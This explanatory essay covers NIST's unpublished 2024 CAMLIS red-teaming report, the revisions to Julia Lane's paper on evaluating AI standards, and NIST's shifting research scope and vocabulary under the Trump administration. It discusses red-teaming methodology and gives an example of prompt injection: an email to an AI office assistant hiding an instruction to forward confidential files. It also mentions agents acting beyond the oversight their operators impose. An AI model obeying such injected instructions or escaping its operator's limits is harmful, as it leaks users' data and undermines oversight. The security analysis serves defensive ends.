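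The company could get further by replacing the definition with rules about what the assistant may say. It might require the assistant never to claim to have feelings, and to suggest a human contact when an employee seems distressed. Two reviewers could then mark the same twenty conversations separately and compare results. If they agreed on nineteen, the rules would be clear enough to use, but if they agreed on only eleven, someone would need to rewrite the rules before testing anything else.

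These rules leave out part of the original risk. An assistant could follow both and still be so pleasant that employees stopped asking colleagues for help. The company would need to record that gap, or managers might take a good score on the two rules as proof that the whole category was under control.

Data privacy is much easier to test. The company can invent an employee, put that person's telephone number in a file that ordinary users shouldn't see, and check whether red teamers can get it. Privacy has its own hard cases, such as a model correctly guessing that someone is ill, but testers can begin without first agreeing on how to define privacy.

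### How damaging is this for NIST AI 600-1?

One defence of the profile is that NIST meant it as voluntary guidance, not a test script. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) is meant to help organisations in every sector manage risks as well as test for them, and it allows them to tailor their measurements to the system and its use. A bank and a school could hardly share one definition of over-reliance. A broad category also leaves room for harms that nobody has thought of yet, whereas testers with a narrow checklist may stop at the end of it. NIST seems to have recognised this danger in the ARIA pilot, where it asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario.

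This defence explains the vagueness, but it leaves companies with a lot of work. A large developer can pay specialists to turn "human-AI configuration" into rules, examples and instructions for reviewers, but a small firm that has added someone else's model to its office software may have nobody who can do it. Kennedy and colleagues hoped that public exercises would help such firms. The ARIA test packets show that NIST knew how to write such guidance, at least for television plots, recipes and travel plans. Similar packets for the categories in NIST AI 600-1 would have been a natural next project, and the CAMLIS testers' comments would have helped whoever wrote them.

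The organisers partly expected this criticism. Kennedy had co-written an earlier paper on the need to adapt lists of harms to local circumstances, and the 2025 paper presents the exercise as partly a response to the complaint that existing lists are too general. People who expect vague categories may be quick to find them. But Reva Schwartz helped to write both NIST AI 600-1 and the organisers' paper, so the group included someone with a personal stake in the profile's success. Readers can also see the difficulty in NIST's own definitions, without having to trust the organisers.

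### What the exercise could not measure

The exercise did not produce a failure rate, because the 139 successes might have come from 200 attempts, in which case about 70% of the attacks worked, or from 20,000, in which case fewer than 1% did. A company would need to respond very differently to these two rates. In the ARIA pilot, NIST asked red teamers to report how many attacks they had tried in each scenario and how many had succeeded. These self-reported counts are rough, but they can be used to calculate a rate.

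A rate for the CAMLIS team would still have been a poor guide to everyday use, because the organisers had selected the testers for their skill at making models fail. NIST AI 600-1 defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and a successful attack does not show how likely the event is. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team similarly distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions.

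A determined attacker does not always produce the worst results. NIST published example scores for three applications in the ARIA pilot on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The meal planner scored 3.39 under red teaming but 6.30 on scripted prompts, many of which were everyday requests about hamburgers and hot dogs. The television application scored 3.55 under red teaming and 4.29 in ordinary use. Only the travel application did worst against red teamers. NIST intended these scores mainly to demonstrate a method, and they reflect how useful the answers were as well as whether they broke any limits. Still, they are a reason to test a product in more than one way, and the CAMLIS exercise used only red teaming.

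The four systems were not a representative sample. Their owners had volunteered them, and a company that expects to do badly is less likely to let thirty skilled attackers test its product in front of its competitors. Systems that were not entered could have been worse. The entry criteria also favoured office software, so the results have little bearing on companion chatbots or medical advice, where an emotional bond or a false statement might do more harm.

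The team was small, too. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. That many people can try many more ideas, but the DEF CON data did not identify which company's model had produced which output, which made the results harder to analyse. At CAMLIS, testers could work together for two days with the systems' owners in the building, and developers could ask how an attack worked while the tester still remembered it. But with so few testers, failing to make a system produce some kind of harmful output is little evidence that it can't. Perhaps nobody on the team spoke the right language or thought of the right question.

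The list of attacks has also aged, because developers have replaced the models of October 2024 with much more capable ones. Some of the 139 methods would presumably fail today, but others may still work on old copies of Llama, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In a later post about red-teaming competitions, NIST argued that security evaluations have to keep changing because real adversaries keep looking for new methods. The attacks would therefore have been most useful to other companies in the first months after the exercise, when many of them were still using models of the same generation. The testers' comments on NIST AI 600-1 stayed useful for longer, because companies could keep using the profile after replacing their models.

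## Why the report and other documents were not published

According to anonymous sources, NIST withheld the 2024 report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, but no public document confirms this. There is better documentation for a second NIST document, a paper by the economist Julia Lane on how to tell whether AI standards work. It came out with a new title and much less discussion of bias, roughly fourteen months after NIST had reportedly approved it as a public draft. The public evidence doesn't show who wanted the changes.

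### Twelve weeks before the inauguration

The exercise at CAMLIS ended on 26 October 2024, ten days before Trump won the presidential election. The authors then had 86 days before the inauguration, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, to write a report and have NIST clear it. WIRED reported that they finished it near the end of Joe Biden's term. The public heard nothing more until WIRED's story in August 2025. A month later, one of the testers wrote in *unofficial publication* that the context was January 2025 and told readers to "draw your own conclusions", but did not claim to know who had stopped the report.

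According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, several people familiar with the matter said that NIST withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. Trump's appointees had no authority over NIST until 20 January 2025, so if the sources are right, career staff or Biden's appointees held the report back because they expected the new administration to dislike it. The Decoder mentions no order from Trump or request from his transition team.

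This account covers only the period before the inauguration. Fear of an incoming administration can't explain why the report was still unpublished in December 2026, since Trump's officials could have released it at any time after taking office. Either someone in the new administration decided against releasing it or nobody took it up again. The anonymous sources don't seem to have addressed that later period.

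### The reasons people have given

Fear of the new administration is the best-supported explanation, because several people gave it as the reason. Exactly how many did, and what jobs they held, is unknown. Their accounts would be strong evidence if they were officials who had attended the same meeting, but hardly better than a single account if they had all heard the same rumour.

The organisers' later behaviour is some indirect evidence that the report was politically sensitive and not merely waiting in a queue. Axios had named NIST before the event, but a year later Kennedy and colleagues called their partner at CAMLIS "undisclosed", even while thanking "our colleagues at NIST". It looks as if someone had become more careful, but the organisers may have decided this themselves, perhaps to protect people still working at NIST.

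One anonymous participant suspected that officials suppressed the report because of political resistance to topics linked to diversity, equity and inclusion. The participant may not have had direct knowledge of the decision. "Harmful bias" is among the 12 categories in NIST AI 600-1, but the public accounts don't list the six categories that the testers used.

A later NIST report is some evidence against this explanation. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot, which included the qualifying round, in November 2025, ten months into Trump's term. It still lists "harmful bias" as a risk that the recipe task represented, and the scripted test questions include one about a friend in a wheelchair and another about "sensory days" at tourist attractions. The new administration therefore didn't stop every red-teaming report that mentioned bias. But officials in January 2025 couldn't have known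 what NIST would later be able to publish, and they may have been more cautious than they needed to be.

Another theory is that the government had shifted its attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Decoder doesn't say whose theory this is. It could explain why NIST gave its staff other work in 2025, but not why it didn't post a finished report, which would have taken little work. A finding that Llama helped people join terrorist groups would also have interested officials worried about national security.

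WIRED also raised the possibility that the government wanted closer relations with technology companies. The report presumably described failures in products from Meta and three smaller companies, so officials had a plausible reason to worry. But the companies had volunteered for the exercise and some had sent representatives, so the results can't have surprised them much. NIST could also have removed the names, as Kennedy and colleagues did a year later when they described the products only by what they could do.

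The companies may also have had contractual rights over publication. What they signed is not public, but if it was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) on NIST's usual terms, an ordinary one-year delay would have ended around the start of 2026.

A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. This person compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco, so the complaint was probably about politics and not just slow paperwork. If the complaint is accurate, the election made an existing problem worse, and Trump's return was at most part of the reason for withholding the report.

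NIST was still releasing some material about red teaming after the election. The *ARIA Program Companion Document*, whose file name is dated 20 December, describes red teaming as one of three ways the programme would test AI systems. A plan for testing is much easier to release than a list of failures, though, because it can't embarrass a company.

None of the accounts suggests that NIST rejected the report because the science was poor or the attacks were too dangerous to describe. Kennedy and colleagues, who were not neutral, call the results "scientifically significant". A list of 139 working attacks might well have needed some cuts, but NIST could have published the comments on its own risk categories without describing any attacks.

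NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to The Decoder. Their silence is weak evidence against an ordinary delay. If the report were still in review, they could have said so without harm, but press offices often refuse to discuss unpublished work.

### Could it have been ordinary delay?

NIST was short of money and staff well before Trump returned to office. In Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the agency "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and mentioned reports that its headquarters was crumbling. The departures and threatened job cuts of early 2025 probably made these problems worse.

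The person looking after the report may also have left. Reva Schwartz was the first author of two planning documents for ARIA, but is not among the eight authors NIST lists for the pilot report (Amironesei and colleagues). By October 2025 Schwartz was working at a private firm. If Schwartz had been guiding the CAMLIS report through review, the outside authors may have lost their only source of news about it.

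Other NIST projects give an idea of the normal pace:

- The ARIA pilot's red teaming took place in September and October 2024, and NIST published the results in November 2025, about thirteen months later.
- Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, reported on another 2024 evaluation, which covered AI-generated text, the year after it took place.
- NIST is drafting guidance on how to document AI models and datasets. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) appeared in September, and NIST released the first public draft in July 2026, ten months later.

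By these standards, publication of the CAMLIS report before the inauguration would have been surprising, so its absence on 20 January 2025 is almost no evidence of political interference. But if the report had followed the same schedule as the ARIA pilot report, it would have appeared in late 2025, and another year has passed since then. Ordinary delay explains the first year much better than the second, especially as the authors had already finished their work.

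NIST can also work quickly when the White House wants something. Toner thought it "really quite heroic" that the agency had met a six-month deadline from Biden's White House with four draft publications. A report that no senior official is asking for lacks that pressure, so it can be hard to tell whether its delay is political or ordinary.

### Julia Lane's paper

Lane is a professor emerita at New York University and a NIST associate. Lane (2025) says in a footnote to *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* that the paper had been registered as NIST AI 100-7 and approved as a public draft as of November 2024. This is Lane's own account, since NIST never released that draft. Lane posted the paper on the public repository arXiv on 16 June 2025.

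The paper explains how to find out whether an AI standard achieves anything. Suppose some government agencies adopt a standard for matching records about the same person, and their share of wrong matches falls from 10% to 6% in a year. If the share at similar agencies without the standard fell from 10% to 7% over the same year, because matching software had improved for everyone, the standard caused only about one percentage point of the improvement. Lane calls the result without the standard the "counterfactual" and discusses several ways to estimate it.

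This paper's subject is hardly provocative. If someone delayed the paper for political reasons, their caution extended well beyond embarrassing test results. The subject could equally suggest an ordinary delay, since few people would have been impatient to read the paper.

In January 2026, NIST published a related report, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). It is numbered GCR 26-069, part of a series for reports by grant holders and contractors, and includes a disclaimer that its contents don't necessarily reflect the views of NIST or the US government. The new report doesn't mention the number NIST AI 100-7 or the earlier approval.

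The change of series matters because a public draft in the NIST AI series would have been a step towards a publication under NIST's own authority. The contractor report is labelled "Final Publication" and belongs more to Lane than to NIST, but NIST otherwise treated it much like a draft. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* reported that NIST was seeking public feedback and planned an online event about it. The article includes an interview with Lane but doesn't mention the earlier version or the delay.

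### What changed between the two versions

The June 2025 text is better to compare with NIST's report. In August 2025 Lane replaced it on arXiv with a 22-page background paper, so the link now opens the replacement first.

| Passage | Text posted in June 2025 | Text published in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards" | "A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development" |
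| Status | NIST AI 100-7, approved as a public draft, according to Lane | Contractor report with a disclaimer |
| One thing a standard might do | "reducing bias" | "adjustment for any systematic propensity of different groups to adopt standards" |
| Records used in social services | Especially hard to link for "marginalized populations" | No such sentence |
| Hoped-for result in social services | "more equitable distribution" | "less error-prone distribution" |
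| A possible goal in education | More of "the minority workforce" trained or earning higher wages | More of "a subset of the workforce" trained or earning higher wages |
| What civil society can contribute | Information about "risks and safety issues", from people whom wrong matches might harm | Information about how to "correct errors in integration processes" |
| Example of a standard in use | An appendix on LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings | No such appendix |
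| People whom poor health data could affect | "elderly and disadvantaged communities" | The same words |

Some of these replacements make the paper worse. Any group of workers is a subset of the workforce, so an agency measuring progress towards the new education goal wouldn't know whom to count. The replacement for "reducing bias" changes the subject from whether an AI system treats people unfairly to which groups tend to adopt standards, yet both versions cite the same international report on ethical and societal concerns about AI. This change looks more like an attempt to avoid the word "bias" than a rethinking of the argument.

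Other changes are improvements, or at least harmless. One aim changed from "reduce harm to individuals denied services" to reducing the number of people "incorrectly denied services", which is easier to measure. "Entity resolution", a technical term for working out which records refer to the same person or business, often became the more familiar "data integration".

The January 2026 report mostly drops the term "bias" but keeps the test for it, recommending that errors be measured "both in total and for different communities". Suppose an agency matches records for 1,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a minority. One system makes errors on 18 of the other 900 people and 2 of the minority, a rate of 2% in both groups. Another makes errors on 9 of the 900 (1%) and 11 of the minority (11%). Both systems make 20 errors, so an agency that counted only the total would miss that the second is much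 less accurate for the minority.

The removal of the LEED appendix is harder to interpret. The appendix described how the US Green Building Council evaluated its own standard in 2016 and judged it a disappointment because it had reached only 1% of American buildings. Someone may have removed the example because green buildings are an environmental subject. An editor could also reasonably have objected that LEED has nothing to do with AI, although the cut removed the paper's most detailed example of a standards body evaluating its own work. A footnote in the new version still cites the case study the appendix relied on.

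If someone tried to remove every politically awkward reference from the new report, they did it carelessly. The report still mentions "disadvantaged communities", and a footnote still cites a NIST page about Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked a year earlier. The body discusses "systematic errors" but cites a NIST publication with "Bias" in its title.

Much of the new material has no obvious connection with politics. The report adds advice on feasibility studies, a warning that randomised trials can be expensive, and examples involving generative AI. A new footnote credits a comment from Tim Simcoe, whose research on standards the paper cites. The report also refers to a Nobel Prize awarded in October 2025, so someone was still revising the text in the last months before publication. Lane may have spent part of the fourteen months responding to sensible criticism.

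The texts therefore show that the paper was late and that somebody replaced much of its language about bias and disadvantaged groups, but not that the political edits caused the delay. NIST may have insisted on the new words, a reviewer may have suggested them, or Lane may have chosen them to improve the paper's chances of publication.

### Other documents from the same months

NIST AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse, may also have stalled around the change of administration. But NIST had released a second draft publicly in January 2025, so only its final endorsement was missing.

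The former employee's remark about similar studies suggests there may be other papers that nobody outside NIST has heard of. The known cases are a poor guide to how many there are. The public learned about the CAMLIS report because dozens of outsiders had taken part, and about the earlier version of Lane's paper because Lane posted it. Neither would have happened with a paper written entirely by NIST employees.

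### Holding back before anyone objects

Anticipatory self-restraint means withholding or softening work because someone might object later. It is a plausible explanation in both cases, but the evidence doesn't prove it in either.

Suppose an official at NIST has a finished report in December 2024. If she publishes it and the new Commerce Secretary dislikes it, her programme may lose its budget. If she waits, hardly anyone will notice. Even a small chance that the new administration will object may be enough to make waiting seem safer, because a quarrel would hurt her, while the delay would hurt the companies that could have used the report.

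An outgoing administration that rushes out new guidance in its final weeks may be trying to constrain its successor. This is a fair argument for leaving Lane's proposals to the next administration, but a weaker one for withholding test results.

The Commerce Department's rules, which applied under both Biden and Trump, don't allow an official to reject a research paper because of its policy implications. The CAMLIS report may not have had this protection. It assessed NIST's own guidance as well as the four products, so an official could have argued that it included "matters of policy" and was an official communication.

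If officials withheld the report because they expected the new administration to object, they may have guessed wrong. The Decoder pointed out that Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 called for the kind of red teaming the unpublished report described. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to diversity and climate change from its risk framework, so some of the fear was justified. The new administration might have accepted the findings and objected only to a few words, but it had no chance to respond if nobody showed it the report.

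Authors can do little about this sort of restraint. If a colleague only suggests waiting until things have settled down, authors have no refusal to appeal and no written order to show a journalist.

### The evidence that would decide between the explanations

The explanations for the CAMLIS report differ in what they would have left behind in NIST's files.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
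|---|---|---|
| Fear of the incoming administration | An email from before 20 January 2025 giving the change of president as a reason to wait | A record showing that nobody had submitted the report for review by then |
| Avoidance of topics linked to diversity | Comments asking the authors to remove passages about bias | A list of the six categories that doesn't include bias |
| A shift towards weapons risks | Emails from 2025 moving the report's staff to other projects | Staff who had time to publish it and asked for permission |
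| Relations with companies | A request for delay from a company, or from an official worried about offending one | Written consent to publication from all four companies |
| Ordinary delay | Technical comments that nobody answered, or a manuscript left with someone who had resigned | An instruction to stop work on a report that was ready |

The easiest evidence to collect would be the routing history in the Publications System, which shows who had the manuscript and when. If the Editorial Review Board approved the report in December 2024, poor science becomes an unlikely explanation. If the report never reached the board, investigators would know whose emails to request next. The routing history wouldn't establish a political motive, however, because the 2022 encryption report also waited for months, apparently for no political reason.

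NIST can black out internal deliberations in its own emails, but Humane Intelligence is not a federal agency and can publish its correspondence unless it has agreed not to. Humane Intelligence's files probably include whatever NIST told the organisers about the release date. A dated message in which someone at NIST blamed the election would be much stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, though that person might only have been repeating what they had heard.

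The most useful testimony would come from NIST's leaders in December 2024 and the officials who replaced them, because both groups could have approved the report. Investigators should ask the former leaders whether they decided to wait, and their successors whether anyone ever showed them the report.

Lane's case should be easier to settle, because the author is known and the text went through several versions. Drafts with tracked changes would show who replaced "bias" and when. If Lane made the change before anyone asked for it, that would be self-restraint. If a NIST reviewer marked it as mandatory, the next question would be whether that reviewer was following an instruction.

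## How wording and research scope were changed from 2025

NIST can shape the evidence on AI before anyone clears a report by choosing what it asks its partners to study. In March 2025 it gave members of its AI consortium a new agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it sought from them. The White House later told NIST to remove several subjects from its main AI framework, NIST rewrote the consortium's terms again, and a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents. Some of these changes affected only vocabulary, but others changed what gets studied. No public evidence shows that anyone altered a measured result.

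### Words, topics and findings

In a hypothetical example, a university lab tests software that banks use to approve loans. The software rejects 8% of creditworthy men and 14% of creditworthy women. If a reviewer changes "unfair" to "unequal" in the lab's report, readers can still see both numbers. If NIST never asks for a comparison between men and women, nobody learns the numbers. If an official changes 14% to 9%, the report's finding is false.

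Readers can find changed wording by comparing drafts, and changed findings by checking the data. A dropped topic is harder to establish because there may be no report to examine, only the contracts and invitations in which NIST described the work it wanted. Clearance rules don't help much either, because a lab can't appeal over a paper that was never commissioned.

Changing the wording of an invitation can also change what researchers study, because they read it partly to guess which proposals will succeed. Deleting "fairness" from a list of wanted skills may therefore discourage work on fairness even if nobody has banned it.

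### The March 2025 agreement, clause by clause

NIST gives its CRADA template to applicants who qualify for the consortium and doesn't seem to have published the March 2025 version. The public knows about that version mainly from a WIRED article, which EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. WIRED quoted several phrases, so its reporters had probably seen the text. The closest public document from before the change is NIST's original invitation to join the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023).

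| Subject | Invitation of November 2023 | Agreement of March 2025, according to WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | An expected skill | Removed |
| Responsible AI | An expected skill | Removed |
| AI fairness | An expected skill | Removed |
| Real and synthetic content | A task: "guidance and tools for authenticating digital content" | No mention of tools for authenticating content, tracking its provenance or labelling synthetic content |
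| Political bias | Not mentioned | A request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" |
| Purpose | "Safe and trustworthy" AI | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| American advantage | Not mentioned | One working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" |

Removing "AI safety" and "responsible AI" may have had little effect on its own, because both terms are broad. A member who studies whether models deceive their users could offer the same expertise under "test, evaluation, validation and verification", a heading NIST still uses.

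Removing "AI fairness" was more likely to change the research. NIST had just stopped asking for fairness expertise, and WIRED reported that the agreement also dropped work on discriminatory behaviour by models. The lab in the loan example could also call its work testing, but a lab with a limited budget would have good reason to propose something else. One researcher at a partner organisation, who feared reprisals and spoke anonymously, told WIRED that algorithms might now discriminate by income or other characteristics without anyone checking. This warning was a prediction and did not describe a project that NIST had stopped.

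The clauses on content were about practical tools: provenance records, which show where a picture or recording came from and how people have edited it, and labels, which tell viewers that software generated it. In early slides about the consortium, NIST had proposed a working group on synthetic content, including deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of people).

NIST continued to work on deepfakes. In March 2026, it told its outside advisory committee about Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme to help forensic examiners decide whether a recording is fake (NIST, 2026). It planned to release the first tools and test data that September. However, the programme serves courts, and examiners usually see a recording long after it has spread, whereas a label could warn viewers while they are watching.

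"Ideological bias" is a legitimate thing to measure. WIRED mentioned a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. A lab could test a chatbot by asking it for the best arguments for and against a tax cut, then asking people from both parties to rate the answers.

Deciding what counts as bias is difficult. In July 2025, Trump signed an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order defined partisan bias as ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and critical race theory. A test based only on those examples would detect left-leaning bias but not right-leaning bias.

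"Human flourishing" is even harder to measure. Another researcher asked WIRED, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" The same complaint applies to "responsible AI", which the 2023 invitation didn't define.

### Who wanted the changes, and what effect they had

Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a non-profit that worked with the institute. Biderman told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House" and that it was unsurprising if the institute had to rewrite its plans to survive. Biderman is a named source, so this is better evidence than most accounts of NIST's decisions, but Biderman didn't claim to have seen an instruction. WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had been involved.

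In January 2025, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Without direct instruction from the White House, NIST's managers could have taken the phrase "ideological bias" from that order and deleted the terms they expected the new administration to dislike.

WIRED also doubted that the new wording would affect most researchers' work. There may also have been little consortium research for the March 2025 agreement to redirect. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that there had been no news of the consortium for some time. NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that the consortium's activities should "resume in earnest" in August. Without records, outsiders can't check whether a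 particular group stopped working on fairness.

NIST's public website did not reflect the new terms. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* page, updated on 14 March 2025, still listed guidance on authenticating digital content among members' tasks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated in June 2025, still described a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". NIST had probably just neglected the pages, but anyone who relied on them would have misunderstood what members were signing.

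### The Action Plan and the risk framework

The White House published its next instruction in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, where it told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

NIST has been slow to make the revision the White House asked for. In March 2026 it told its advisory committee that the revised framework was still to come. In August, NIST still said on its website that a revision was in progress, and it kept the 2023 text available in the meantime. Companies were therefore using the old framework more than a year after the White House's request. Deleting a few phrases would take little work, so NIST may be making broader changes, or a finished revision may be waiting for approval.

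The effect will depend on what advice NIST removes along with the words, which the instruction doesn't specify. If a passage on DEI advises companies to recruit people from different backgrounds to oversee their AI systems, NIST could delete that advice without affecting how anyone measures the systems' errors. But if it also deleted advice to compare errors between groups, a bank using the framework as its checklist might never discover the gap between men and women in the loan example.

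The instruction also names the framework but not its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, which lists harmful bias as a risk. If NIST revises only the framework, a company could find a risk in the profile that no longer appears in the framework.

The word "misinformation" has proved hard to avoid, because models produce so much misinformation themselves. Ten months after the plan directed NIST to remove the word from the framework, NIST announced a new research group whose first listed subject was misinformation.

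### A new agreement in May 2026

That group was part of a reorganisation of the consortium, which NIST announced on 29 May 2026. In its formal notice, NIST (2026) said it was revising the scope of the consortium's research, and cited Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan. The 2023 invitation had cited Biden's order. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

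The list of skills had also become shorter. The 2023 invitation had 17 entries, but NIST's version of October 2026 has 11. AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness are still missing, and four more entries have disappeared:

- trustworthy AI
- red teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methodologies, which study people and technology together

The only addition is security vulnerabilities, which suggests that the topic changed as well as the vocabulary. The 2024 exercise at CAMLIS covered security vulnerabilities, such as an office assistant revealing a colleague's telephone number, but also problems that are not security vulnerabilities, such as the assistant encouraging lonely employees to depend on it.

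The six task groups suggest a less drastic change. One supports ARIA, the programme behind the 2024 qualifying round, by developing ways to assess AI's risks and impacts. Another prepares "zero drafts" on testing, early versions of standards that NIST gives to private standards bodies. Two more work on evaluation methods and on templates for documenting AI systems. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, which fits the administration's interest in weapons.

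The remaining group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), works with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, and aims to help intelligence analysts use language models. NIST's description does not mention discrimination, so the group does not seem to restore NIST's work on fairness, though someone who searched the announcement for "bias" could easily conclude that it does.

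PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, lists authenticating digital content among the consortium's focus areas. If the summary is right, NIST restored, in general terms, at least one subject that it had removed fourteen months earlier.

NIST also changed what outsiders can learn about the consortium's work. In 2023 it promised that this work would be "open and transparent". The current invitation repeats most of that sentence but omits those words, and says that members will receive the complete list of activities.

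In July 2026, NIST answered members' questions about the amended agreement, saying that it limits them to one approved statement about the consortium. They may also repost NIST's own announcements, but NIST wrote that "any further public statements should not be made" and warned that it will take "appropriate action" against members who make them. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, whose staff will clear it with the public affairs office.

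NIST has a sound reason for some of this, because a company could use its membership to imply that the government had approved its product. The approved statement says that NIST doesn't endorse products. But a ban on false claims of endorsement would have been enough. In 2024, NIST published a collection of members' own statements about the project. A member who now spoke as openly as Biderman did in March 2025 might be breaking its agreement.

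### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) changed the vocabulary of the whole executive branch. It directed agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't laws. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. Agencies don't have to rewrite old documents, and for now the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation on the definition.

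Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes the order's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This is an odd basis for a measurement agency's vocabulary, because NIST is supposed to find out how capable a system is, and using the new name assumes part of the answer before any testing.

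NIST updated its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), to use the new term the day after Trump signed the order. The page still has its original publication date, so a reader might think that NIST was using the term nine years early. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, over four months before the order. The order exempts old documents, but this report was new and came out under the new term.

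Other parts of the website use less consistent wording. The consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium, and its application form has a question about the "AI expertise" an organisation would bring, below a list of skills in "super intelligence".

Safety work has continued under the new name. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* gave developers ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and sharing information publicly. Most researchers would call this AI safety, so NIST evidently remained interested in the subject after removing that phrase from the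 consortium's skills.

The new term makes some documents less precise. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The order applies almost the same word to everything the legal definition covers, including software that only recommends things, such as films. A reader who finds a federal guide to "super intelligence security" has to read further to learn whether it concerns hypothetical future machines or a shop's existing chatbot.

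Dickey expects organisations to have trouble managing two vocabularies. A hospital's contract might require its software supplier to follow NIST's guidance on "artificial intelligence", while the newest guidance mentions only "super intelligence". The shared legal definition suggests the guidance still applies, but the hospital and the supplier may each have to pay a lawyer to confirm it, an inconvenience that wouldn't make the software less safe.

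### One taxonomy before and after the order

NIST's work on adversarial machine learning shows how to distinguish a new term from new content. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. An attacker might plant false examples in the training data, or alter a road sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. NIST classified such attacks and the defences against them in its AI 100-2 series, including a March 2025 edition. It published a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December.

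The draft's abstract follows the 2025 abstract almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". This substitution does not change the technical content. The draft's keywords still include "artificial intelligence", which will help people searching for the old term. One of the five authors works at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has kept "AI" in its name.

The abstract also replaces "NIST Trustworthy and Responsible AI report", the description used in the 2025 edition, with "NIST Special Publication 2400 report". The order on super intelligence did not require that change. NIST may just have moved the taxonomy to a new series, although it also dropped "trustworthy" and "responsible" from the consortium's list of skills.

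The draft's content has changed too. NIST (2026) announced that it focuses on attacks on AI agents and includes a new index of them. For example, an attacker could email an AI office assistant a message containing a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. NIST had published experiments on this kind of attack in January 2025, using an imitation of Google's office software. So there was a technical reason for the new focus twenty months before the order.

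An abstract can't show whether NIST dropped a particular attack or defence from the body of the report, but both editions are public. Any security researcher can compare the attacks and defences they list and object before the comment period ends. Consortium members who disliked their new agreement in March 2025 had no comparable public process.

### Neutrality or a different ideology

The administration's main argument is that it is removing politics from AI. Trump said in July 2025 that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". On this view, Biden's officials had written their own values into NIST's work, and Trump's officials were entitled to take them out.

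The 2023 invitation gives this argument some support, since it described the consortium as "in service of the priorities and taskings" in Biden's executive order and referred to aligning AI with "our societal norms and values". People disagree about those values, and a new president can reasonably choose others. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, also points out that tension between science and politics at NIST is not new.

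Critics reply that the administration has replaced one set of political preferences with another. The think tank Brookings compared the instruction on the AI RMF, together with the rules for federal contractors, to top-down censorship. The comparison is too strong for the framework alone, because companies can still study and write about anything NIST deletes from it. It better describes the limits on what consortium members can say, which Brookings was not discussing.

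The digital-rights group EFF argued that the Action Plan targets efforts to prevent racist and sexist output, a problem developers have struggled with for over a decade. If fewer people measure the problem, companies will find it harder to fix, and people denied a loan by a biased system may never learn why.

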